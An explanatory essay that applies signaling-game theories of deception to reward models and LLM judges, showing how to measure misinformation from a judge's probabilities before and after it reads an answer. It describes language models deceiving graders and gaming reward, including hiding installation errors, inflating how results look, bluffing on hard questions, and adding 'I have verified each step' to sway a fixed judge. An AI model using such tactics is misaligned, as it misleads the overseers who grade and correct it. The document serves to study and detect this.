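# Reward models and LLM judges as receivers: measuring deception from their probabilities

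## Senders, receivers and automated judges

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between two parties, one of which knows something the other does not. Philosophers and biologists use these games to study how signals acquire meaning and how some come to mislead. In recent years, AI researchers have applied the same ideas to large language models (LLMs). A language model that answers a question is sending a message, and developers train it partly by grading its answers. The grader may be a person, but it is often another model, either a reward model or an LLM judge, that outputs a number. Researchers can therefore make a comparison that is awkward to make with people, between the probability that the grader gives to the truth before it reads an answer and the probability it gives afterwards, to see whether the answer lowered it.

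### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the basic signaling game in 1969 to explain how individuals could arrive at a common language. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) breaks a round into four steps. A sender observes the state of the world, which the receiver cannot see. The sender then picks a signal. The receiver sees the signal and chooses an act. Both then receive payoffs that depend only on the state and the act. At first no rule ties signals to states, so a signal means nothing until the two players settle into using it in a regular way.

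Prairie dogs, which call out when they see a predator, play something close to this game. The state is whether a hawk is overhead, which the caller knows and its feeding neighbor does not. The message is the call, and the neighbor's possible acts are to run for the burrow or keep eating. If both animals do best when the neighbor runs from a real hawk and otherwise keeps eating, their interests coincide. Lewis considered only games in which the players' interests coincide in this way.

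Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who took up the game in a 2010 book, also studied cases where interests conflict. Alarm calls are one example. Fallis and Lewis (Peter J. Lewis, not David) point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that an animal sometimes gives the call with no predator in sight, to scare off competitors for food or mates. Suppose a feeding animal gives a 2% probability to a hawk being overhead, and nine calls in ten are honest. The probability a receiver gives to a state is its credence, and its credence before any message arrives is its prior, here 2%. When the animal hears a call, it should raise its credence to 90%, its posterior, and run. If there is no hawk, the call has moved the receiver from nearly right to badly wrong and left the caller alone with the food.

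Running is the receiver's best policy in this example, even if it knows that one call in ten is false. But if false calls became common enough, a call would hardly raise the receiver's credence, and the receiver would do better to keep eating.

### Deception without intention

On the traditional philosophical analysis, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. This excludes much of the deception found among animals. Fireflies and butterflies, for example, have evolved signals and markings that fool predators or prey, but no one thinks the insects intend to deceive. Fallis and Lewis describe how Skyrms loosened the traditional analysis to include such cases.

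Skyrms dropped the requirement that the receiver end up with an outright false belief. The message only has to move the receiver's probabilities away from the truth, which makes it misinformation (philosophers disagree about the exact formula). For example, a big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor holds a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Skyrms also wanted his theory to cover bacteria, so he wrote about the probabilities of states rather than what the receiver believes. Fallis and Lewis do the same, and mention in a footnote that one might even want to speak of deceiving simple machines.

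Skyrms and most biologists who study animal deception require that the sender benefit, rather than that it intend to mislead. Some such condition is needed to exclude messages that mislead by accident. Benefit excludes them because, when a misleading signal benefits its senders, natural selection or learning favors those senders, and the signal recurs because it misleads. Functional deception is misinformation that a sender produces because it benefits from it, whether or not it has any intentions. Skyrms also requires that the benefit come at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis accept the general view but reject several details of his formal version.

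### From animals to language models

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applies this account to AI, starting from a definition by the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. An AI system deceives a person when the person registers a signal from it, responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, and X is false. The paper makes one change to the definition, so that withholding a signal can also count as deception. Biologists had left silence out because they mostly study rivals, who have no obligations to each other, whereas people expect an AI assistant to cooperate.

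They interpret "benefit" as lower loss or higher reward, the quantities that training optimizes. This makes the account fit machines better than animals, because a developer chooses the reward and can read it off, while a biologist has to infer benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure. Requiring a benefit also separates deception from error, since a false statement that doesn't benefit the system is a mistake. The distinction is useful because a developer can try to reduce deception by changing what is rewarded, whereas mistakes have many causes, including chance. White lies still count as deception under this definition, even when they help the listener.

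Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, applied the functional account in an experiment. They had 18 language models play two-player games with two options each. The model chose an option, then wrote the other player a message in its own words, and the other player moved last. No prompt told the model to deceive. The researchers counted how often the message named the option the model had not chosen, over 144 trials per condition.

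In 11 of the 18 models, false messages were significantly more common in a competitive game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, than in a game where every payoff was zero. This suggests that the false messages in those models were not mere noise, which should have been about equally common in both games. Eleven models also sent more false messages when the message went out before the other player's move than when it came too late to matter. Only four models showed a difference between the competitive game and a cooperative one, and sensitivity to payoffs held up in four models after a correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence is therefore good for some models and weak for the rest. Taylor and Bergen make no claim about intentions, and they measured what the models sent, not what any receiver came to believe.

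Shkolnikov (2026) objects to this whole line of work in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The paper's example is a program that flips two coins, one to settle whether it "will" or "will not" trade on insider information and the other to settle whether it "will" or "will not" admit it. A quarter of the time it announces an illegal trade and a cover-up. The output looks deceptive, but nothing in the program selects the false report because it misleads anyone. The example is a good reason not to infer a scheme from a single transcript. It is a weaker objection to the functional account, which requires that the misleading message occur because it benefits the sender, since the coins' odds don't depend on whether concealment is profitable. Shkolnikov proposes a comparison much like Taylor and Bergen's, to test whether a model favors denying a trade that it made, which protects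 its gains, over confessing to a trade that it never made, which is equally false but gains it nothing.

The definition does not require the receiver to be human. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) adopt a functional definition and state that the receiver may be a person, another AI system or an evaluation system. They depart from Skyrms on one point, comparing the receiver's belief with the sender's belief instead of with the actual state of the world. For language models, the actual state is easier to use, because one can often check whether a model's answer is correct, whereas what the model believes is disputed.

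### Training as a signaling game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that turned raw text predictors into assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they have the language model produce many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

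Every part of Lewis's game has a counterpart here.

| Part of the game | Alarm call | Training from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| State | Is there a hawk? | Is the answer correct? |
| Sender | The calling animal | The language model |
| Message | The call | The answer |
| Receiver | The feeding neighbor | A human rater, a reward model or an LLM judge |
| Act | Run or keep eating | Give a score, or pick one of two answers |
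| Sender's payoff | Food the neighbor leaves behind | The score |
| What makes a profitable message recur | Selection or learning | The training update |

The sender and receiver both benefit when the receiver approves a correct answer. When the receiver approves a wrong answer, the sender still benefits, but the receiver has made a mistake. This conflict of interest is unintended. It arises because the developers wanted to reward the quality of the answer but instead reward the sender according to the receiver's judgment of it.

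*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this conflict mathematically. In its opening example, an AI assistant tries to install software for a user and the installation fails. The assistant can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it so that the computer discards it. The rater sees only the screen. A clean screen might mean that the assistant did nothing or that it hid a failure, and an optimistic rater will prefer the clean screen to the error message.

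In the general model, the rater observes *o* and forms a belief *B(s | o)*, the probability of each possible course of events *s* given what is visible. If *G(s)* is the true value of a course of events, the rater judges by the expected value under that belief:

$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

RLHF then trains the sender to maximize the rater's estimate of *G* instead of *G* itself. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a model's behavior increases the rater's overestimation of the true value, making its results look better than they are. They proved that if events fully determine what the rater sees, a model that is optimal for the rater's estimate but not for the true reward must show deceptive inflation, waste effort on making a good impression, or both. The proof relies on the receiver's beliefs and does not refer to the model's intentions.

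In the unrealistic case where a rater knew exactly how the sender behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, the rater would discount the clean screen by the right amount, and the average estimate would match the average truth. Such a rater would be like the neighbors that learn how many alarm calls are false. Training usually gives the sender a much easier target, a fixed receiver whose reaction to a message does not adapt to how the sender uses it. In the recipe Lambert describes, the language model learns against a reward model whose training is already over. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) sets up this game almost literally. One language model learns by reinforcement to persuade a second, whose parameters stay frozen, and the first model's reward is the gain from persuasion.

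### Three kinds of receiver

A human rater grades one answer or picks the better of two. The choice presumably reflects the rater's credence about which answer is right, along with tastes in tone and length, but only the choice is recorded.

A reward model stands in for many such raters. Developers usually build it from the instruction-following language model, adding a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a question and an answer into a single score. They then train it on pairs of answers so that the one people preferred gets the higher score. The reward model therefore learns what people tend to choose, and correctness affects the score only to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it. Turning the score into a credence takes further steps.

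An LLM judge needs no such training, because it is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess another model's work. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to disregard the length and order of the answers, and to finish with a verdict for one assistant, the other, or a tie. Developers use judges mostly to evaluate models, but also to produce preference data for training that they would otherwise have paid people to provide. A judge's reactions come from all of its training rather than from a particular group of raters, so there is less reason in advance to expect it to make the same errors as a given group of people.

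### Why put a machine in the receiver's place

To find out whether a message misled someone, an investigator needs the receiver's credence before and after reading it. Asking people for their credence is slow and gives rough answers, and a person who has read a persuasive answer cannot return to their earlier state. A model can start from an identical state every time, so the investigator can show it the same question a thousand times, with and without the answer, or with one sentence altered. The model's credence, or something like one, is available as a number: the probability it assigns to the word "yes", a percentage it states when asked, or a score.

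LLM judges are also cheaper than human ones. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a judgment by a frontier model at under a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human feedback is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. An investigator measuring deception can therefore detect small shifts in an LLM judge's credence, but those shifts may be consistently different from the ones people would undergo.

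*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) substitutes a language model for the human receiver. In one of its four settings, a model plays a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. Another model reports what the buyer would believe about each feature of the house before and after the conversation. Deception is measured as the increase in the error of these beliefs relative to the facts, averaged over the seller's utterances. On 60 dialogues that 20 people had rated for deceptiveness, this measure had a correlation of 0.788 with the human ratings, compared with 0.584 to 0.738 for four other measures.

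That is encouraging, but the people were onlookers who rated how deceptive a dialogue was on a scale from 1 to 5. Nobody measured what they themselves came to believe about the house, and a person may rate a seller as deceptive because the seller failed to fool them.

In one study, models trained to score well with an automated grader also misled people more often, which shows why the substitution needs testing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models with a reward function based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. They then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. On a set of reading questions, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as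 correct, rose by 24.1%.

A message that misleads an LLM judge may not mislead a person, and one that misleads a person may not mislead the judge. Lambert cites evidence that LLM judges prefer their own answers to those of other models, so an answer may win a judge over by sounding like the judge without changing a person's credence. Conversely, a hurried person may miss a bug that takes an hour to find, while a model that reads the whole program in seconds may catch it.

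## Measuring misinformation from a receiver's credences

Measuring misinformation from a judge's credences before and after it reads an answer requires a rule for deciding whether the change made them worse. Skyrms proposed such a rule for signaling games, and Fallis and Lewis corrected it to handle a simple case where it fails. A harder problem is that the receiver's posterior in a signaling game follows from how the sender actually uses its messages, while a judge's credence follows from its training. The two can differ widely, so a message may mislead a judge without being misinformation in the theory's sense.

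### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms measures the information that a message *m* carries about a state *s* by the change in the state's probability:

$$I(m, s) = \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid m)}{P(s)}$$

*P(s)* is the receiver's prior probability for state *s*, and *P(s | m)* is its posterior probability after message *m*. Information is measured in bits, so a message that doubles a state's probability carries one bit in its favor, and one that halves it carries one bit against it. Skyrms defines misinformation as a message that lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one.

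Fallis and Lewis retell his main example as a story about mating. A species has three equally common kinds of female: land-dwelling, amphibious and aquatic. A female knows her own kind and signals to a male, who cannot tell the kinds apart and must choose where to mate. Each cell below gives the female's payoff, then the male's.

| Kind of female | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
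| Land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Land-dwelling and amphibious females do best on the beach. The male would do slightly better on land with a land-dwelling female and in the water with an amphibious one, but only if he knew which she was. Suppose these two kinds share one signal and aquatic females use another. The shared signal changes his credences in land-dwelling, amphibious and aquatic from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and he goes to the beach, where he is sure of a payoff of 8. If the female is amphibious, Skyrms's definition counts the signal as misinformation because it raises the probability that she is land-dwelling from 1/3 to 1/2, even though it raises the probability that she is amphibious by the same amount.

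Fallis and Lewis object with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and shows you that the third is empty. Your credences make the same move, from thirds to (1/2, 1/2, 0), but you know more than you did. With three or more states, ruling out one raises your credence in the others, so Skyrms's definition counts even ruling out a false state as misleading. Oddly, it can also count both a move and its reverse as misleading, as when the first state is true and your credences go from equal thirds to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and back.

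This mistake affected Skyrms's argument, against Kant, that deception could be universal, which relied on a variant of the mating game. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replied that the signals in that variant merely leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, likewise call the original game a case of strategic withholding, which they distinguish from deception. Skyrms's definition would also count an explanation as misinformation if it correctly eliminated option C on a multiple-choice question but left the judge undecided between A and B.

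### Scoring credences

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's idea that misinformation moves credences away from the truth, but they judge the credences as a whole. A message misleads if it makes them less accurate. Formal epistemologists, who study rational belief mathematically, have proposed several measures of accuracy. The two best known are the log score and the Brier penalty:

$$L = \log_2 p_{\text{true}} \qquad\qquad B = \sum_i (p_i - v_i)^2$$

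Here $p_i$ is the credence in state *i*, and $v_i$ is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. The log score has a maximum of 0, and higher is better. The Brier penalty runs from 0 for certainty in the true state to 2 for certainty in a false one, so lower is better.

A different signaling pattern produces a message that really does mislead. Land-dwelling females now give a "land" signal 7/9 of the time and an "amphibious" signal 2/9 of the time, and amphibious females do the reverse. A male who receives the "land" signal should have credences of (7/9, 2/9, 0). If the female is in fact amphibious, his credence in the truth has fallen, but he has also correctly ruled out an aquatic female, so we need the scores to tell whether he is worse off overall.

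| Male's credences when the female is amphibious | Log score | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before any signal: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1.585 | 0.67 |
| After the shared signal: (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −1.000 | 0.50 |
| After the "land" signal: (7/9, 2/9, 0) | −2.170 | 1.21 |

The "land" signal worsens his log score by 0.585 bits and nearly doubles his Brier penalty. The shared signal improves both scores, as expected if the shell game is progress.

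Fallis and Lewis also give an argument that does not depend on choosing a score. Suppose the second of three states is true. The credences (2/3, 1/3, 0) are no better than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because they give the truth the same probability and put all the rest on one false state. The credences (7/9, 2/9, 0) are clearly worse than (2/3, 1/3, 0), because probability has moved from the truth to a falsehood. They are therefore also worse than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

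The two scores can disagree when there are three or more states, because the log score depends only on the credence in the true state, while the Brier penalty also depends on how the remaining credence is spread over the false ones. Suppose the male moves from thirds to (0.65, 0.35, 0) and the female is amphibious. His log score improves slightly, since 0.35 is more than 1/3, but his Brier penalty rises from 0.67 to 0.85. The Brier penalty can even rise when a person rules out a false state. Someone with credences (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), where the first state is true, moves to (1/4, 3/4, 0) on learning that the third is false, and the penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.13. The shell-game objection therefore applies to Brier too. Fallis and Lewis leave the choice of score open, but this objection is a good reason to prefer the log score for questions with several possible answers. The log score's main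 drawback is that it falls to minus infinity if a receiver gives the truth no probability, so a single overconfident reading can dominate an average.

With only two states, the scores always agree about the direction of a change. This is the usual situation for a judge, since an answer is either correct or incorrect. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer a 0.40 probability of being correct, then reads the justification and raises this to 0.75. The true state is "incorrect", and its probability has dropped from 0.60 to 0.25:

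$$\log_2 \frac{0.25}{0.60} = -1.26$$

The justification raised the judge's credence that the answer was correct from 0.40 to 0.75. Because the answer was wrong, the judge lost 1.26 bits. If the answer had been correct, the same rise would have gained it 0.91 bits. The investigator therefore has to know whether the answer was right, as well as how the judge reacted, to tell whether the justification misinformed it.

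Bits also don't measure how much harm a message did. Suppose a judge accepts any answer to which it gives a probability above 0.5. If a message raises the judge's probability for a wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.40, the judge loses 0.66 bits but still rejects the answer. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 loses only 0.29 bits, but the judge then accepts the answer. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) separates these effects. In its terms, deception concerns what the receiver believes, and a message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision.

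### Less accurate than what?

The calculations so far compare the posterior with the prior. Sobel instead compares the posterior with the credences that another available message would have produced. On this definition, a message is deceptive if the credences it produces are a mixture of those another message would have produced and credences that give the truth zero probability. The shared signal in the mating game is therefore deceptive if the amphibious female could have revealed her kind.

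Sobel rejects the prior as the baseline partly because a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. This could easily happen with a judge. Suppose a developer requires an explanation with every answer, and any explanation, even one that points out its own weakest step, raises the judge's credence that a wrong answer is correct from 0.40 to at least 0.50. Every explanation of a wrong answer then misleads relative to the prior. If the baseline is instead the candid explanation, which leaves the judge at 0.50, that explanation doesn't mislead, and a slick one that raises the credence to 0.75 misleads by one bit.

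Sobel's standard is strict, however. With two states, every message is deceptive unless it gives the truth the highest probability that any available message would. The standard also requires a list of the messages the sender could have sent, which for a language model is endless. Comparing with the prior is more practical because it takes only two readings of the judge's probability, one before the message and one after. A candid version of the same answer is a useful second baseline because it shows how much of the judge's shift came from how the model presented its case.

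### A receiver that knows the sender

In the mating game, the male's 7/9 is not a measurement of any animal's state of mind. It comes from Bayes' rule, applied to the way females use the signal:

$$P(s \mid m) = \frac{\sigma(m \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} \sigma(m \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

The term σ(*m* | *s*) is the share of the time that a sender in state *s* sends *m*. Fallis and Lewis assume that evolution or learning has adjusted the receiver to respond to this strategy as well as possible, as if he knew it. Sobel calls beliefs that follow from the sender's strategy rational, and contrasts them with the beliefs of a credulous receiver, who takes every message to mean what it ordinarily means. A judge's beliefs usually fall somewhere in between. It may discount a boast, but the discount comes from its training and stays the same when the sender's strategy changes.

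Suppose half of all answers are correct, and some end with the line "I have verified each step." In a judge's training text, 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones had this line. By Bayes' rule, an answer with the line has an 80% chance of being correct. Suppose the judge has learned this probability exactly. We then train a language model against the judge. Including the line raises the model's score, so the model eventually adds it to every answer.

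The line now appears equally often in right and wrong answers, so the theory's posterior stays at 0.5 and, by that measure, the line misinforms nobody. But the judge still raises its probability that an answer is right from 0.5 to 0.8 whenever it reads the line. When the answer is wrong, the probability it gives to the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a loss of 1.32 bits. When the answer is right, it gains 0.68 bits. Over all answers, the judge loses an average of 0.32 bits by reading the line.

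In the theory, individual messages may mislead a receiver who updates correctly on the sender's strategy, but over all the sender's messages he must gain or break even on average. The male who receives a "land" signal loses 0.585 bits on the 2/9 of occasions when the female is amphibious and gains 1.22 bits on the rest, for an average gain of 0.82. So if a judge's log score falls on average over a model's correct and incorrect answers together, the judge is not updating correctly on how the model uses words. A rise is less informative, because the judge can gain from some cues while the model exploits others.

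In many cases, only part of the loss will come from the judge's failure to adapt. If the model put the line in 60% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the theory's posterior would be 0.67. Even a well-adjusted receiver would then lose 0.585 bits on a wrong answer with the line. A judge stuck at 0.8 would lose 1.32 bits, and the extra 0.74 would come from its failure to adapt. An investigator with enough answers of known correctness can estimate both parts.

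Gregory McWhirter's account, which Fallis and Lewis discuss, gives a reason to count the extra part as deception. McWhirter's receivers know only how the average sender uses a signal, and an individual sender deceives them when it benefits from using the signal differently. Here, the writers whose text trained the judge set the average usage, and the language model departs from it. Fallis and Lewis reject this as a general definition because it leaves out deception by a whole population that uses a signal in the same way, and because it can count a message as deceptive even when it makes the receiver's credences more accurate. Neither objection applies to the wrong answers in the example, which come from a single divergent sender and make the judge less accurate.

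Sobel similarly argues that deception depends on how the sender's audience will interpret a message, and allows that a reasonable audience may be credulous, fully rational or a mixture. Inflated advertising claims that every buyer discounts are lies that deceive no one, but the same claims would deceive a buyer who took them literally. A judge's loss in bits is therefore misinformation for that judge, but whether it is also misinformation for another receiver depends on what that receiver has learned about the sender. Human raters who have read a few hundred of the model's answers may ignore "I have verified each step" while the phrase still influences a fixed judge.

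### Fireflies at equilibrium

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Suppose that before seeing a flash, a male gives a 20% probability to a mate being nearby, 10% to a predator and 70% to neither. While the mimicry is new, a flash changes these to 95% for a mate and 5% for a predator. If the flash came from a predator, it has lowered his credence in a predator from 10% to 5%, a loss of one bit.

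For males that have adapted, a flash given by every mate and every predator rules out an empty patch of forest but doesn't change the ratio of mates to predators. The male's credence in a predator rises to 33%, a gain of 1.74 bits, and he may still approach because a mate is likely enough to justify the risk. This case is like the shell game, so Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator's flash is not misleading at equilibrium and therefore not deceptive. They call it sneaky. Likewise, a receiver who had adapted to the model would learn nothing false from the line about verified steps.

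Their concession does not apply to a model that exploits a fixed judge. Fallis and Lewis say that the flash was misleading when the mimicry began, and a fixed judge is like a male firefly that never adapts beyond that stage. Developers can retrain the judge, much as the males can adapt, but until they do, the model will keep exploiting it.

Some of their colleagues think this concedes too much. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, separate what a signal means from the information it carries. They take its meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Among *Photinus* fireflies, the flash means that a receptive female is present. It keeps that meaning when a predator gives it, and is then false, however well the males have adapted. On this view, a model that writes "I have verified each step" when it has not sends a false message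 even if no reader believes it. This is a sensible way to talk about language, because words have settled meanings before any training begins. But it is a test of the message's content, and an investigator can apply it without looking at the receiver's credences.

### When does the sender benefit?

Misinformation becomes functional deception only if the sender produces it because the sender benefits. Researchers disagree about what to compare the sender's payoff with. Skyrms compares it with what the sender would have received if the receiver had known the truth. An amphibious female who sends the "land" signal gets 10 on the beach. If the male had known she was amphibious, he would have taken her to the water, where she gets 2, so she benefits from the signal. Skyrms applies the same test to the receiver, who gets 8 instead of 10 and so is worse off.

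Fallis and Lewis show that a sender can pass this test by accident. In one of their games, the sender gets a payoff of 4 from a misleading signal and would have got 0 if the receiver had been fully informed. But another signal, which doesn't mislead, has a payoff of 12, and the average payoff of the signals the sender currently uses is 4.5. Selection favors signals with above-average payoffs, so the misleading one dies out, and its payoff doesn't explain why it was sent.

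The test can also miss real cases. In another of their games, a misleading signal gives the sender a payoff of 5 and the only alternative gives 2, so the misleading signal spreads. The sender would get 10 if the receiver were fully informed, but no available signal would reveal the truth. By Skyrms's comparison, the sender has lost by misleading the receiver, even though selection favors the misleading signal.

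Fallis and Lewis conclude that the benefit must explain why the misleading message keeps occurring. They also drop Skyrms's requirement that the receiver be made worse off, because harm to the receiver doesn't explain why the message recurs. Skyrms was ambivalent about including the requirement, writing, "I do not think that much hangs on the choice."

Shea and colleagues use another baseline, the payoff each party would get without signaling. In their example, a quarter of males are of high quality, and females want to mate only with those. All the high-quality males and a third of the others give a costly display. A low-quality male who displays lowers the female's credence in the truth from 3/4 to 1/2. If she accepts him, his net payoff is 1.5, compared with 1 without signaling. Fallis and Lewis agree that this is deception. But females accept only half of the displaying males, and a rejected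 low-quality male gets 0.5, so he breaks even on average. Whether he benefits therefore depends on whether one counts a single success or his average over many attempts.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, would remove both benefit and harm from the definition. On their account, something is deceptive because it has the function of causing misinformation, and the deceiver often benefits directly but need not. They argue partly from cases of animals that deceive on behalf of their relatives. Fallis and Lewis reply that the deceiver's genes benefit in such cases, which keeps the benefit condition but broadens what counts as a benefit.

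If a language model's payoff is its reward, its average reward on a question can serve as the baseline, because reinforcement learning typically makes an answer more common if it scores above that average, much as selection does with signals. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to a correct answer, 0.75 to a wrong answer with a persuasive justification and 0.3 to an admission that the model doesn't know. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time and gives the persuasive wrong answer the rest of the time, its average is 0.885, and training will make the wrong answer rarer. If the question is too hard for the model, and it admits ignorance 70% of the time and bluffs with the persuasive wrong answer the rest, its average is 0.435, and training will make the bluff more common. The judge loses the same number of bits to the wrong answer in both cases. On Skyrms's comparison, both are deception, because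 a judge that knew the truth would have given the wrong answer a low score. On the view of Fallis and Lewis, only the bluff on the hard question is deception, since that is where the misleading answer recurs because of its reward.

This makes deception harder to establish than misinformation. An investigator can measure misinformation with the judge's credences and the right answer, but showing that training favors it also requires the scores of the model's other answers, or a record of how often misleading answers appeared as training went on.

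### Single messages or whole channels

Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that the single message, which we have so far treated as the thing that misleads, is the wrong unit to study. In information theory, an encoder and a decoder together make up a channel, and engineers judge the channel by how well its output serves the people who use it. Martínez treats the sender as the encoder and the receiver as the decoder, who together build a channel from states to acts. Each wants something different from the channel, so the question is how well it serves them both.

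Martínez applies this to the mating game. Among the channels where neither party could do better without the other doing worse, the best for the female gives her an average payoff of 10 and the male 8.7. The best for the male gives him 10 and her 4.7. A channel halfway between these two gives her 7.3 and him 9.3. Both do better with it than without signals, when the male would always choose the water and the averages would be 4 for her and 6.7 for him.

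One way to build the halfway channel uses three signals, which send the male to the land, the water or the beach. Land-dwelling females use the beach signal 70% of the time and the land signal otherwise. Amphibious females use the beach signal 30% of the time and the water signal otherwise, and aquatic females always use the water signal. A male who receives the beach signal has credences of (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the female is amphibious, his credence in the truth has fallen from 0.33 to 0.30, a loss of 0.15 bits, and his Brier penalty has risen from 0.67 to 0.98. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2. She has deceived him by Skyrms's definition, and the signal is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard. Yet the arrangement as a whole is an exact compromise between them, and Martínez finds it awkward to say that she is manipulating him.

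Defenders of Skyrms's definition can accept the arithmetic and still call the message deceptive. A fair arrangement can include misleading messages, and Martínez disputes only the talk of manipulation that goes with the definition, not the definition itself. Skyrms and Barrett's account of meaning offers one way to explain what is wrong with the individual message. If a signal gets its meaning from cases where the two parties want the same thing, a use that departs from that meaning is false, whatever the average payoffs. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a blog post on the paper, takes a similar position. It accepts that senders and receivers have different interests in what they communicate, but still distinguishes messages shaped to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from messages shaped to control someone else's decision.

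Training gives another reason to resist the cooperative reading. The halfway channel isn't stable, because an amphibious female would gain by using the beach signal more often, and Martínez notes that only the two extremes on the line of best compromises are equilibria. Training moves a language model toward whatever scores best, and a fixed judge doesn't change in response. The channel could be a joint product of the model and the judge only if someone kept adjusting the judge as the model changed.

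Martínez's point about averages still matters for measurement. In the halfway channel, the male's log score rises by an average of 0.74 bits per signal, even though some signals mislead him. A model's explanations might likewise make a judge more accurate overall while misleading it on some wrong answers. An investigator who scored only the wrong answers would then mistake a useful channel for a harmful one. Scoring the correct answers too takes little extra work, and it gives the average needed to tell whether the judge has fallen behind the model.

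## Reading a probability from an LLM judge

A verdict of "yes, correct" does not show how probable the judge thought the answer was, before or after it read the justification. An investigator can compute that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words, or ask the judge to state it. The computed number is exact but often a poor credence, and the stated number, though rougher, did better in a direct comparison. Most of the strongest models now provide only the stated number.

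### From the next token to a verdict probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a prompt contains a question and a proposed answer and ends, "Is the answer correct? Reply yes or no." The investigator reads the distribution at that point instead of letting the model pick a word. It might look like this:

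| Next token | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 | yes |
| "yes" | 0.09 | yes |
| "No" | 0.16 | no |
| "The" | 0.12 | neither |
| All others | 0.08 | neither |

The investigator adds up the tokens for each verdict and divides the total for yes by the total for both:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{Q_{\text{yes}}}{Q_{\text{yes}} + Q_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{yes}}$ is the total probability of the tokens that count as yes, and $Q_{\text{no}}$ is the total for those that count as no. In the example, this gives a verdict probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.80. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) computed the verdict probability for three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model judged its own solutions to math problems.

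The division leaves out the 0.20 that went to neither verdict, even though a model that begins with "The" may be about to write "The answer is wrong". If most of the probability goes to such openings, the result describes only a small part of what the model would do. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered various losses, and ended its prompts with "Final answer is:" because early trials showed that this cue usually made the model begin with its verdict.

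Reading a probability also requires choosing which tokens count as a yes or a no. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of the three judges, a loose rule that accepts any token starting with "no" matches 765 tokens, including "not" and "November". Gulati and Wunder compared loose matching with exact matching by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. It never differed by more than 0.0011 between the two rules, presumably because a model just asked for a yes or no gives "November" almost no probability.

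### What a short list of tokens hides

Commercial interfaces that show token probabilities typically list only the 20 most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder recomputed their readings from only the top 20, and the ranking of answers barely changed. In at most 7 of 4,883 cases, the list contained no verdict token.

Unlike ranking, the log score depends on the exact size of a small probability. Suppose the list gives "Yes" 0.9996 and contains no form of "No". The verdict probability is then exactly 1, and if the answer is wrong, the log score is minus infinity. The unlisted tokens share at most 0.0004, so the investigator can instead conclude that the log score is −11.3 or lower. The investigator can't tell from the list how much lower it is.

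Such extreme readings are common. Across Gulati and Wunder's six pairings of a model with a set of problems, between 68% and 96% of verdict probabilities lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Near these extremes, a tiny shift in probability can cause a large loss in bits. If a justification raises a judge's probability for a wrong answer from 0.98 to 0.999, the judge loses 4.3 bits, although it would have accepted the answer anyway. If the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.75, the verdict changes but the judge loses only 1.26 bits. An investigator can limit any single loss to 6.6 bits by treating every reading above 0.99 as 0.99 and every reading below 0.01 as 0.01. The choice of limits affects the average loss, so the investigator should report it.

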